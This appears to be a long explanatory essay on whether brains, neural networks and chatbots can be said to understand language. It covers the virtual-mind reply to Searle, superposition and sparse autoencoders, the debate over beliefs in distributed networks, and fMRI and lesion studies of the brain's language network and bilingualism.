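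The book *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2007) contains replies to Bennett and Hacker from Searle and Daniel Dennett. A review of it, *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2008), reports Dennett's view that neuroscientists have discovered that brains do things very like what we say people do. He thinks extending the old words to cover these discoveries is a mark of progress. Physicists did something similar when they extended "wave" from water to sound and light, and nobody now thinks they were talking nonsense.

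This is a good answer to the charge of nonsense, but it doesn't justify the Churchlands' wording. If brains understand English only in an extended sense, then the sentence about neurons uses two senses of understanding, the ordinary one that neurons lack and the extended one that brains have. And if the extended sense is loose enough, a neuron that responds to one word might count as understanding that word.

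Searle replies that Bennett and Hacker confuse the evidence for a mental state with the state itself. We learn that other people are in pain by watching them, but pain is not behaviour, and someone could be in pain without showing it. The same seems true of understanding. A completely paralysed patient might follow every word of the news on the radio. But we would naturally say that the patient understands the news, and Searle's argument gives no reason to say that the patient's brain does.

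Carrie Figdor goes further in *Pieces of Mind* (2018). When biologists write that a neuron prefers something or that a fruit fly decides, Figdor thinks they mean it literally and may well be right. Part of the argument is that scientists often fit the same mathematical models to these cases as to people. For example, a model psychologists developed for human decisions also fits the choices of fruit flies. If Figdor is right, Bennett and Hacker can't settle which things have preferences by reflecting on words.

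But nobody has a model of understanding English that fits both a person and a single neuron, so Figdor's argument doesn't count against the first half of the Churchlands' sentence. It doesn't help much with the second half either, because a model of how people read a sentence is usually also a model of what their brains do as they read. We therefore can't tell from the model's fit whether the person or the brain is the reader. For human beings the choice rarely matters in practice, because each person has one brain and is never separated from it.

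### One program, two speakers

With a computer, the choice does matter. When Roger Schank described his group's story-reading program in 1978, he wrote in the title that the computer understood, but in the paper itself that the program did. Defenders of the systems reply to Searle give a third answer, that the whole room understands. Other critics of Searle say that running the program might create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the room, and that this mind might understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this view, called the virtual mind reply, to Marvin Minsky and to Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, who suggested it when Searle's argument first appeared in 1980. In 1989 Tim Maudlin wrote that Searle had done nothing to rule out separate minds existing at the same time in one physical system.

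David Cole gave the reply its most detailed defence. He points out that Searle says very little about the conversations in the Chinese room. If people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will not be about Searle, because his height, breakfast and opinions have no effect on them. If anyone understands these questions, it is somebody with a different life story, so Cole thinks that Searle's ignorance of Chinese does not show whether anyone does.

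Cole then imagines a single program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in the two languages express different memories and beliefs, and whoever answers in one language denies knowing the other. If the Chinese answerer and the Korean answerer were both the same thing as the whole system, they would be the same thing as each other. But each knows a language the other doesn't, so they can't be the same. Cole concludes that neither is the system. Strictly, the argument shows only that at least one of them isn't, but it would be odd to identify one with the system and not the other.

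The argument depends on *C* and *K* being two minds, and their answers don't establish that. A bilingual ghostwriter could answer letters as a widow in Shanghai and as a student in Seoul, each of whom denies knowing the other's language. The only person who knew either language would be the ghostwriter, who would know both. Looking inside Cole's program in Evans's way would help show whether it is like the ghostwriter. If damage that wiped out what *C* knew about railways always wiped out what *K* knew about them too, one would suspect that both drew on a single store of knowledge. If each could lose that knowledge without the other losing it, the case for two minds would be stronger.

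Roger Penrose rejects the virtual mind reply for a different reason. He imagines the calculation spread over a population the size of India's, and finds it very implausible that this would produce a disembodied understanding without affecting the consciousness of the people doing the work. But the understanding would not be disembodied, since it would depend on what those people did. They also need not notice it, just as the conscious neurons in Cole's earlier thought experiment do not notice that Cole speaks English.

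### The candidates in an AI system

David Chalmers takes up the same question for today's chatbots in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him as saying that he has received hundreds of emails from people who have talked with a language model at length. Some of these people believe they have met a conscious being. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review his candidates for what such people are talking to and add two of their own.

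One candidate is the model itself, meaning the network's design and its stored weights. Chalmers rejects it because a model is abstract and need not be running anywhere, stays the same during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different conversations. These are good reasons not to think of the model as the participant in a chat. They are weaker reasons to deny that it knows English, since a person's English doesn't change much during a conversation either. But weights that sit unused on a disk can't answer anybody. In Kenny's terms, they look more like the vehicle of an ability than like something that has the ability.

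Another candidate is the hardware running the model. But the company serving a chatbot may process one message in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, and the same chip may process several people's conversations at once. If the hardware were what understood, a user who asked three questions could be talking to three different listeners, each also in conversation with other people.

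Philosophers have therefore turned to a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the machines are. This is a problem when a company switches models halfway through the conversation. Chalmers prefers a "thread", which continues through the switch because the new model takes over the record of the conversation. The abstract of his Selfridge Lecture at Lehigh University describes threads as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, so he isn't claiming that they have minds like ours.

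The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2025) denies that a person talking with a language model is talking with a lasting individual. The model produces each token in a separate run through its network, and Birch thinks too little connects one run with the next. The only connections he finds are the transcript and the matching weights. He calls the lasting conversation partner an illusion and compares it to a fictional character such as Frodo Baggins. A forum post, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, replies that an online shopping cart is real even though it is a virtual object.

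Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch overlooks most of what connects the runs. As the model handles each token, it stores intermediate results, and at every later token it looks up the relevant ones. In Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, the prediction at token 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of these connections carry something like a plan. When researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", activity that stood for "rabbit" appeared before Claude had written the first word of the line. If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it would have those words but not the plan, and it might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that switching to another model would mean switching to a different mind, and they prefer virtual instances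 to threads.

Their account of how companies run these models weakens the reply to Birch. When a conversation moves to a different server, companies usually recompute the stored results from the transcript, and the same weights produce almost exactly the same results. So the transcript and the weights determine nearly everything that those 64,000 connections carry. Birch may have underestimated how much the transcript and weights contain, but he was right that nothing else has to be carried from one step to the next.

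The remaining candidate is the character the model presents, such as the helpful assistant most users meet. Beckmann and Butlin studied a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, had drifted into speaking as a supposedly conscious being. They asked it ten times who it was, and each time it called itself a "ghost in the machine". They then shifted some of its stored results by about 15 per cent along a direction associated with the assistant character, only at the tokens the model had written. When they asked ten more times, it called itself a language model every time. This suggests that a character has a basis inside the network that experimenters can find and change. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the idea that each such character is a separate mind, either within one conversation or across all the conversations in which it appears, but they don't claim to have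 shown it.

Asking the AI system which of these it is would not settle the matter, because its answer may reveal more about its training than about what it is. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were trained on five conceptions of what "I" refers to. In one, "I" referred to the model's weight file, and in another, to the particular process now running.

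The candidates can also differ in which languages they know. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a French farmer who speaks no English. If the character is the bearer, it knows no English, even though the model could write an English sonnet as soon as the user asked it to stop playing. Cole's program raised the same problem. Shanahan treats chatbots as playing a role, or even many roles at once, and on that view the farmer's ignorance is only part of the role.

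In the Lehigh talk, Chalmers compares threads to the television series *Severance*, in which employees undergo an operation that stops them from remembering home while at work, or work while at home. Both halves of each employee still speak English. Similarly, two conversations with the same model have no access to what the user said in the other, unless the company has added a memory feature, but both depend on the same weights for their English. If damage to those weights ruined the model's English, it would do so in every conversation at once, just as the loss of "John" took away ten sentences together in Evans's example. So even if each thread is a separate speaker, they all have the same vehicle for their English.

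## How can a network store many things when no unit stores any one of them?

A network can store many things by giving each one a pattern of activity over many units, with each unit taking part in many patterns. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a distributed representation. They recommend it over a local representation, in which chimpanzees, gorillas and onions would each have their own unit. Twenty units that can be on or off can stand for only 20 things in a local scheme, but they have 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, different patterns.

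In the simplest version of this scheme, a group of units can show only one pattern at a time. If the patterns for chimpanzees and onions use the same units, the network has trouble representing that chimpanzees like onions. Hinton and colleagues therefore give each role its own group of units, one for whoever does the liking and another for whatever they like, but keep the representation within each group distributed. They consider this compatible with the evidence that different brain regions do different jobs, and describe their representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

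A network stores items in its weights, which last after a pattern of activity has ended. To store an item, a learning procedure changes many weights very slightly so that the units can reproduce the item's pattern when they receive part of it. When the pattern for chimpanzees, for example, is not active, it does not exist anywhere in the network. The weights can re-create it, but each weight also helps to re-create many other patterns, so nobody can point to one place where the network stores information about chimpanzees.

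Hinton and colleagues think that human memory has the strengths and weaknesses of a distributed network. People can often recall someone from a partial description, such as an intelligent actor who is also a politician, even if part of the description is wrong. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will also think it more likely that gorillas do. In a distributed network this happens automatically, because the patterns for the two apes overlap and a change that affects one also affects the other. But the overlap can also cause the network to produce a plausible pattern that was never stored, much as people misremember.

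### A memory with sixteen weights

A very small network makes it easiest to see how several items can share every weight. Suppose it has four input units and four output units, and every input connects to every output, which makes 16 weights. It has no biases and no function *f*, so each output is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. The network has to store three pairs of patterns, which might be codes for three English words and their French translations.

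| English | Input | Output | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | *x*<sub>1</sub> = (1, 1, 1, 1) | *y*<sub>1</sub> = (1, 1, −1, −1) | chien |
| cat | *x*<sub>2</sub> = (1, −1, 1, −1) | *y*<sub>2</sub> = (1, −1, −1, 1) | chat |
| fish | *x*<sub>3</sub> = (1, 1, −1, −1) | *y*<sub>3</sub> = (1, −1, 1, −1) | poisson |

To find the weight between an input unit and an output unit, multiply the values that the two units should have for *dog*, do the same for *cat* and *fish*, add up the three products and divide by four. In matrix notation, where *x*<sup>T</sup> is *x* written as a row, this gives

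$$W = \tfrac14\left(y_1x_1^{\mathsf T} + y_2x_2^{\mathsf T} + y_3x_3^{\mathsf T}\right) = \tfrac14\begin{pmatrix}3&1&1&-1\\-1&1&1&3\\-1&1&-3&-1\\-1&-3&1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row holds the weights into one output unit. The first output should be 1 for all three words, so the first row is the sum of the three inputs, divided by four.

When the network receives the code for *dog*, its first output is (3 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 1. The others are (−1 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4 = 1, (−1 + 1 − 3 − 1)/4 = −1 and (−1 − 3 + 1 − 1)/4 = −1, so the network has produced the code for *chien*. The other two words work as well:

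$$Wx_2 = \tfrac14(4,-4,-4,4) = y_2, \qquad Wx_3 = \tfrac14(4,-4,4,-4) = y_3$$

The pairs do not interfere because the three inputs are orthogonal, or at right angles. If you multiply two different inputs element by element and add up the results, you always get 0; for *dog* and *cat*, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1. An input multiplied by itself in this way gives 4. So when *dog* comes in, the contributions from *cat* and *fish* vanish:

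$$Wx_1 = \tfrac14\left(y_1(x_1\cdot x_1) + y_2(x_2\cdot x_1) + y_3(x_3\cdot x_1)\right) = \tfrac14(4y_1 + 0 + 0) = y_1$$

Each of the three pairs adds either 1/4 or −1/4 to every weight, so no weight belongs to any one word. Three such numbers can't sum to zero, so all 16 weights are in use. Philosophers call this superpositional storage because the network stores the pairs on top of one another in the same weights.

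Deleting any one weight changes one of the outputs for all three words. Without the 3/4 at the top left, the first output falls from 1 to 0.25 for every word. If you delete the 1/4 next to it instead, the first output falls to 0.75 for *dog* and *fish* and rises to 1.25 for *cat*. Deleting any other weight also changes an output by either 0.75 or 0.25. Since every correct output is 1 or −1, no single deletion can change an output's sign. If only the signs matter, the network can lose any one weight and still translate all three words.

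Suppose we now delete the first two weights in the top row together. For *dog* and *fish*, the first output is 1 − 0.75 − 0.25 = 0, which has no sign. For *cat*, it is 1 − 0.75 + 0.25 = 0.5, which still has the right sign. An experimenter who saw *dog* and *fish* fail while *cat* survived might conclude that these two weights stored *dog* and *fish*, but *cat* contributed as much to each weight as *dog* or *fish* did.

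### More features than units

A space of four dimensions has room for only four directions at right angles to one another, so the little network could store one more word without interference, but not two. Likewise, a layer of 10,000 units could represent at most 10,000 features if every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others. Many researchers think that language models represent more features than they have units by using directions that are only almost at right angles, an arrangement called superposition.

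Three features can share two units. Suppose football has the direction (1, 0), tax has (−0.5, 0.87) and soup has (−0.5, −0.87), which are equally spaced round a circle. A text about tax then gives the first unit an activity of −0.5 and the second 0.87. Multiplying these activities by a feature's direction, element by element, and adding the results gives the strength of that feature. Tax scores 1, while football and soup both score −0.5. A function that turns negative numbers into zero, like the *f* common in today's networks, leaves only tax.

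A text about a tax on soup produces the activity (−1, 0), which gives tax and soup a reading of 0.5 each, half the correct value. If the text is also about football, the three directions cancel to (0, 0), the same activity that a text about none of them produces. So the arrangement works only if few features are active at once. It also makes single units hard to interpret, because the first unit's activity changes for football, tax and soup, which are unrelated.

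Large layers have room for many more features. Two random directions in a 10,000-dimensional space typically overlap by only about 1/√10,000, or 0.01. If 100 features with such directions are active at equal strength, they would typically change the reading of any other feature by about √100 × 0.01 = 0.1, which is small compared with the reading of 1 for a feature that is present. A trained network's directions aren't random, but the calculation shows why a layer of this size could represent far more than 10,000 features.

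Researchers who want to find these directions don't know in advance what they stand for. One common method is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activity of one layer of the language model. The autoencoder has to reproduce that activity after passing it through a much wider middle layer in which almost all the units must be zero. Each middle unit has its own direction in the language model's layer, and the autoencoder rebuilds the activity by adding up the directions of the few middle units that aren't zero. Such methods are called sparse dictionary learning because the directions act as a dictionary, and each pattern of activity is built from a few of its entries.

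*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses the best-known case, in which Templeton and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million middle units, of which only about 100 were active at a time. One became active for text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified the corresponding direction in Claude's own activity, Claude began to talk obsessively about the bridge. So the direction carried information about the bridge, and amplifying it was enough to make Claude, which could already write about bridges, bring up this one.

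The dictionary has gaps, since just over half of London's 32 boroughs seemed to have a middle unit of their own. Just under half of the middle units seemed interpretable, and Claude itself did the interpreting. The middle unit for the Golden Gate Bridge could also respond to other bridges. Chalmers adds that a feature need not be a concept. Another middle unit is active when Claude is being sycophantic, but someone can flatter without thinking about flattery or even having the concept.

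### Are the features really there?

An autoencoder can describe a layer's activity well with a few directions, called features, even if the language model itself doesn't work with them. The usual reason for preferring features to the model's own units, or neurons, is that a circuit made of units would have to be far larger. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim.

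Arora and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and sentences that test subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". Some examples are harder, such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete" and not with the nearer "managers". To test a circuit, they kept its components working and set all the others to their average activity. A circuit's faithfulness is 1 if the model's preference for the right verb fully survives and 0 if none of it does. They also removed the circuit to check that the preference disappeared.

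Earlier researchers had mostly compared the autoencoder's features with the output of a block of units, which mixes the activities of individual units. Arora and colleagues looked at the units before this mixing, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller. With a better method of estimating how much each unit matters, circuits of about 200 units gave nearly perfect scores, as good as circuits of the same size made from autoencoder features.

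They also list several defects of the learned features. An autoencoder never reproduces the activity exactly, and the part it misses has no interpretation. One feature can split into several more specific ones. A specific feature can also absorb cases from a general one, so that a feature for bridges might not activate for the Golden Gate Bridge because that bridge has its own feature. The boundaries between features therefore depend partly on the autoencoder, not only on the model it describes.

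This result removes one argument for treating an autoencoder's features as the network's real components and the network's units as a jumble. It doesn't rule out superposition. Two hundred units is still a lot for choosing between "is" and "are", and the test doesn't show that these units do nothing else.

There may not be a single right list of components. The network with 16 weights has more than one, even though we know every weight. Storing *fish* with two other pairs instead of *dog* and *cat* would produce the same weights. One pair has the input (1, 0, 1, 0) and the output (1, 0, −1, 0), and the other has the input (0, 1, 0, 1) and the output (0, 1, 0, −1). (The rule is the same, except that the products for these two pairs are divided by two instead of four.) Nothing in the weights shows that *dog* and *cat* are the real items and the other two are not. They are the natural items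 only because people use the network by giving it the codes for *dog* and *cat*.

### Seventeen propositions

If no weight belongs to any one word, the network may not have separate items of knowledge at all. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), the philosophers Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that some networks do not, and that if human memory works like these networks, people have no beliefs. They built Network A with 16 input units, four units in the middle and one output unit, for a total of 68 weights and five biases, and trained it on 16 propositions. The first eight digits of each input stood for an animal and the other eight for something it might have, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. Ten of the propositions were true, such as "Fish have gills", and six were false, such as "Cats have fins". Training stopped once the output was above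 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. They then trained Network B in the same way on the same propositions and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs".

Ramsey and colleagues compare these networks with the everyday view of belief. On that view, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have reasoned from either belief or from both, and most people would assume that there is a fact about which he used. The everyday view therefore treats beliefs as separate states with meanings, each of which can affect what a person thinks or does on some occasions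 and not others. Ramsey and colleagues call this propositional modularity.

They find nothing like it in Network A. Many of the network's weights and biases play a part whenever it evaluates a proposition, and each of them helps to store many propositions. They think it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur played any part in the network's answer about cats. Networks A and B differ in many weights, but no set of these differences is the information that fish have eggs. More networks trained on slightly different lists could all store "Dogs have fur" without their weights sharing anything that a scientist could use in a law.

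They argue only that if the best account of human memory turns out to be a network of this kind, science will discard beliefs as it discarded phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Paul Churchland had already argued that science might do away with beliefs, partly because he expected models of this sort to succeed. It is a little odd that, despite these doubts about belief, he was so willing to say that a brain understands English.

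The networks could handle some propositions outside the training list. Network A correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", although its training had included neither. But the codes for fur, paws, fleas and legs all contain at least four 1s, while those for scales, fins, gills and eggs contain two or three. A network could therefore get all 17 propositions and the two new ones right with the single rule that fish have the things whose codes contain fewer than four 1s, and dogs and cats have the others. If Network A learned something like this rule, it had no separate beliefs about fur and gills because it had learned only one thing. Ramsey and colleagues call their networks tiny toys, and their conditional claim does not depend on the details. But because one rule is enough, these networks are a poor illustration of many separate facts stored on top of one another.

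### Can a belief be spread out and still be separate?

In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) accepts that distributed networks have no separate part for each proposition. But Egan argues that the stored propositions can still have effects of their own, because a state can cause things even when it is spread over many parts. Molecular geneticists treat the gene for sickle-cell anaemia as one thing that causes one condition. A biochemist may see nothing special in the complex of chemicals that makes up the gene, but the gene still causes the disease.

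Egan also thinks that Henry's lapse involves more than one belief. Someone who forgets that they unplugged the phone also forgets that they unplugged something, and no longer believes that callers can't get through. So even in everyday psychology, people probably don't gain or lose beliefs strictly one at a time.

Ramsey and colleagues considered whether a network might store its propositions separately in some way that nobody had noticed. They admitted that this would seriously undermine their argument, but thought their critics should have to find such a case. Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel did so, according to Egan, by describing a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread out.

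The network with 16 weights can also be made to forget one word, *cat*, by subtracting that word's contribution, ¼*y*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup>, from the weights. All 16 weights change by 1/4, and the network then outputs four zeros for *cat* but still translates *dog* and *fish* perfectly. This is a small-scale version of Henry's lapse, and it happens even though every weight helps store every word.

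Clouseau's question also has an answer here, because we can calculate how much the stored translation of *cat* contributes to the result. When the input is *dog*, that contribution is ¼*y*<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub> · *x*<sub>1</sub>), which is zero. If the codes for the two words had overlapped, so that *x*<sub>2</sub> · *x*<sub>1</sub> was 2, half of *chat* would have been mixed into the answer for *dog*.

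A defender of Ramsey and colleagues can reply that this network is too simple a case. Its inputs are orthogonal and its outputs are simple sums, so the contributions of the three words add up. In a network with a middle layer and a function *f*, they usually don't. Stored items may then change one another's effects, and there may be no way to say how much of an answer is due to each. I think this reply is right about Network A and many larger networks, but a defender who makes it gives up the general claim. Daniel Haybron (2000) makes a similar distinction. According to PhilArchive's summary of his paper, he argues that any problem with explaining what a network does by selected items in its memory comes from storing many items in the same weights, not from spreading each item out. But *dog*, *cat* and *fish* share all their weights and their contributions can still be separated, so this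 kind of storage doesn't always cause the problem.

The philosopher Andy Clark argues in *Beyond Eliminativism* that a good explanation can group together physically different mechanisms, and that talk of beliefs may do this even if no separate state inside a person corresponds to each belief. For example, one person may have £20 in coins and another £20 in a bank's computer. The two have nothing physical in common, but economists can still say a lot about what people do with £20. On Clark's view, it wouldn't matter much if the networks that store "Dogs have fur" had no common pattern in their weights. Stich reports that Clark also thinks individual beliefs can have effects of their own even when a network's storage is, in Clark's phrase, "inextricably mushy".

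Ramsey and colleagues took much of their picture of networks from Paul Smolensky. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) held that the numbers in such a network correspond to features finer-grained than the concepts people consciously use, but he later made a case for belief in reply to Ramsey and colleagues. Geometry shows how networks with very different weights might share a belief. Suppose a network has no middle layer and outputs "true" whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. If each possible setting of the weights is a point in space, all the settings that give "true" for "Dogs have fur" lie on one side of a flat boundary. The networks with these settings share a property that can be stated exactly in terms of weights and inputs. If the network has a middle layer, as Networks A and B do, the boundary is no longer flat, and the shared property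 may amount to little more than outputting "true" for "Dogs have fur".

### Thoughts in the activity and beliefs in the weights

Another way to defend the existence of beliefs is to look for them in a network's activity instead of its weights. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four middle units take on a particular pattern of activity, and some critics suggested that this pattern is the belief. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs outlast patterns of activity. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but you probably weren't thinking about it before this sentence. People also have many beliefs at once, while a network has only one pattern of activity at a time.

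Superposition helps with the second of these objections, since a single pattern can contain a hundred active features. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nicholas Shea (2007) offers a way to compare such patterns between networks. He argues that the clusters the patterns form carry meaning, rather than any single pattern or the units that produce it. Two networks with different numbers of units can then represent the same thing if the clusters in each are related to one another in the same way.

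The objection about lasting beliefs remains, and Chalmers responds by distinguishing two kinds of belief. A *dispositional* belief, such as a person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, persists during sleep and can become active when needed. An *occurrent* belief, or judgement, is active at a particular moment. Chalmers says that in a neural network the weights would encode dispositional beliefs and the activity would encode judgements. Ramsey and colleagues had considered a similar proposal, in which a belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce a certain pattern. They objected that these dispositions are not separate in Network A, so there is no fact about which of them contributed to an answer and which did not.

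Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought logger" that would take in the full computational details of an AI system and list its goals and judgements over time. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80 per cent confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. An extended version would also record the system's reasons by linking each judgement to the earlier ones that led to it. A log of this kind for Clouseau would show whether he had reasoned from the hotel or from the train. If anyone builds a reliable logger of this kind for a distributed network, Ramsey and colleagues will have been wrong about that network.

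Nobody is close to listing a network's thoughts yet. Sparse autoencoders mostly find individual concepts, without showing how the network combines them. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole proposition would not be enough, because a system might represent a war as something that has happened or as something to bring about. Feng and colleagues (2024) made a start on combining concepts by training one detector for names, another for countries, and a third that determines which name goes with which country. Together, the three detectors can be used to decode "Greg lives in Italy" from a model's activity.

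Researchers have found separate judgements in at least one network. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained detectors to read from the network's activity what was on each square, such as a black piece on e4. When they changed the activity to the pattern for a white piece on e4, the network's moves became more suitable for a board with a white piece there. So the network had a state that stood for one proposition and had its own effect on the moves. Ramsey and colleagues could still say that this state is only a passing judgement. Lasting beliefs would have to be in the weights, where attempts to edit single facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, have had mixed results.

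Chalmers thinks a system can have beliefs and goals even if its design has no separate parts for them. For readers who doubt that AI systems have minds, he proposes "generalized propositional attitudes", which do not require a mind. A thermostat has these, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70. This lower standard makes the question easier. A thermostat has only one reading and one goal, so it doesn't raise the problem of separating thousands of beliefs stored in the same weights.

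How much this matters for knowledge of a language depends on what that knowledge is. If it is an ability, as Kenny thinks, the argument of Ramsey and colleagues does not count against it, because the network with 16 weights can translate three words whether or not it has a separate state for each. Evans also requires a single state behind all ten sentences about John. On his view, a large network might use all 100 of his sentences correctly without tacitly knowing what any word in them means, if the contributions of different words could not be separated even in principle.

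## Where is language in the human brain, and what do single cells carry?

In 1861 the Paris surgeon Paul Broca examined a dying patient named Leborgne, who could say almost nothing except "tan" but seemed to understand much of what people told him. After Leborgne died, Broca found damage in his left frontal lobe. In 1874 the German physician Carl Wernicke described patients with damage farther back, in the left temporal lobe. According to *Primary Progressive Aphasia Treatment*, strokes there leave people with fluent but incomprehensible "word-salad" and poor comprehension. The two kinds of aphasia, or language loss from brain damage, looked like a double dissociation between speaking and understanding.

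The American psychologist Karl Lashley thought this way of dividing up the brain was a mistake. He trained rats to run mazes, cut out pieces of their cortex (the brain's outer layer), and found that their errors depended much more on how much he removed than on where. The network with 16 weights behaves a little like this, since deleting any one weight slightly worsens its output for all three words. But a rat in a maze uses sight, smell and touch, so damage in different places could hurt its performance for different reasons. Rats also have no language, so the experiments could not show whether human brains have a special place for it.

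Broca's conclusion has needed revision too. When Nina Dronkers and colleagues scanned Leborgne's preserved brain in 2007, they found damage reaching far deeper than the surface area Broca had identified. Leborgne's inability to speak may have had as much to do with this deeper damage as with the damage at the surface.

### The language network

Functional MRI lets researchers study language in the brains of living people. It tracks blood oxygen, which rises and falls with the activity of nearby neurons. *The language network as a natural kind* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) describes how a few minutes of scanning can find the areas that respond to language. The person in the scanner reads sentences such as "nobody could have predicted the earthquake" and strings of made-up words such as "u bizby acworrily mape las pome". Both make the reader look at letters and perhaps sound them out,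 but only the sentences have grammar and meaning. The areas that respond more to the sentences make up the language network, which in most people lies in the left frontal and temporal lobes.

The exact positions of the language areas differ from person to person, and areas with other functions lie beside them. If researchers average many brains, they may mix one person's language area with another person's area for planning mouth movements. Fedorenko and colleagues therefore locate the language network in each person separately before testing what it does. They attribute much of the earlier confusion to averaging and to names such as "Broca's area", which different researchers have used for different patches of brain.

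The language network is active when people listen, read, speak or type, and it also responds to sign language. It responds more to "The flumpy blork was clooding in the meaves" than to a list of made-up words, so grammar affects it even when the main words are made up. Every part of the network seems to deal with both grammar and vocabulary, and researchers have not found a separate part for each.

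The language network responds little or not at all when people do arithmetic, solve logic puzzles, listen to music, read computer code or work out what someone else is thinking. It responds at least twice as strongly to language as to any of the other tasks tested. Connected stories activate it no more than lists of unrelated sentences do, which suggests that following a story depends partly on other areas. Fedorenko and colleagues admit that "language" is only an approximate name for what the network does.

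In the terms of the music box, these scans show that activity in the network *carries information about* whether someone is using language, but not that anyone *needs* that activity to use it. The network is unlikely to be just a product of the reading task. Stanford University's *Potential language-specific brain network identified* reports that Cory Shain and Evelina Fedorenko, using scans of 1,199 people, could find the network from the way activity in different areas rises and falls together, even when people were resting or doing a puzzle.

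Malik-Moraleda, Ayyash and colleagues (2022), in *The universal language network*, looked for the language network in 86 native speakers of 45 languages. Each person listened to passages from *Alice in Wonderland* in their native language, similar passages distorted until they were unintelligible, and a language they did not know. In the left-hemisphere network, the average signal rose by 2.13 per cent for the native language, 0.84 per cent for the distorted speech, 0.76 per cent for the unfamiliar language and 0.04 per cent for hard sums. Responses varied less between languages than between individuals. However, the study had only one or two speakers of each language, so it could not have detected small differences between particular languages.

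Some neuroscientists object to talk of a language network. Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) answered the review by Fedorenko and colleagues with a letter arguing that language is widely distributed across the brain. Forkel and Hagoort (2024), in *Redefining language networks*, stress the nerve fibres that connect distant areas and say that no single area of cortex can account for language. That last point is compatible with the network Fedorenko and colleagues describe, which has several areas connected by fibres. Their dispute with Drijvers and colleagues is partly about what counts as language. Many areas outside the network become active when people follow a story, but most of them also respond to pictures or silent films.

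### Two languages in one brain

Everyone in the study of 45 languages also spoke English, so each participant knew at least two languages. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, scans of bilingual and multilingual people show much the same network for each of their languages. But the smallest volume that a scanner usually measures contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so two languages could use different neurons in the same volume and still look the same on the scan.

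Surgeons can test smaller areas. Before removing a tumour or the source of someone's seizures, they often wake the patient, apply a weak electric current to one point on the cortex after another, and ask the patient to name pictures. If the patient repeatedly can't find the word while the current is on, the surgeon tries to spare that point. George Ojemann and Harry Whitaker reported in 1978 that two bilingual patients had some points where the current disrupted both languages and others where it disrupted mainly one. In 2004, Timothy Lucas and colleagues reported both shared and language-specific points in 25 bilingual patients.

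These results suggest that a person may briefly need slightly different tissue to name things in each language. But they cover only naming, which is a small part of knowing a language, and the weaker language may simply be easier to disrupt at some points. The current can also interfere with tissue that a patient could manage without. *Consensus recommendations for clinical functional MRI applied to language mapping* lists errors of meaning and trouble finding words as effects of stimulating the middle part of the left frontal lobe, but predicts only temporary problems if the same tissue is removed.

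Strokes don't usually destroy one of a bilingual person's languages and spare the other, which one would expect to happen often if the languages depended on separate tissue. When Michel Paradis reviewed 132 published cases of bilingual aphasia in 2001, both languages had recovered to a similar degree in about 60 per cent, and only one had come back in about 7 per cent. These figures probably exaggerate how separate the languages are, because doctors are more likely to write up a patient who has lost French and kept Arabic than one who has lost some of each.

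A language that seems lost may still be stored in the brain. In 1982 Paradis and colleagues described a nun in Morocco who spoke French and Arabic and had injured her head in a moped accident. On some days she could speak Arabic but hardly any French, and on others it was the other way round. Yet she could translate into the language that she couldn't speak spontaneously that day. The injury had evidently not destroyed whatever stored her French. Her case resembles that of Chomsky's imaginary patient, who regained English without any teaching.

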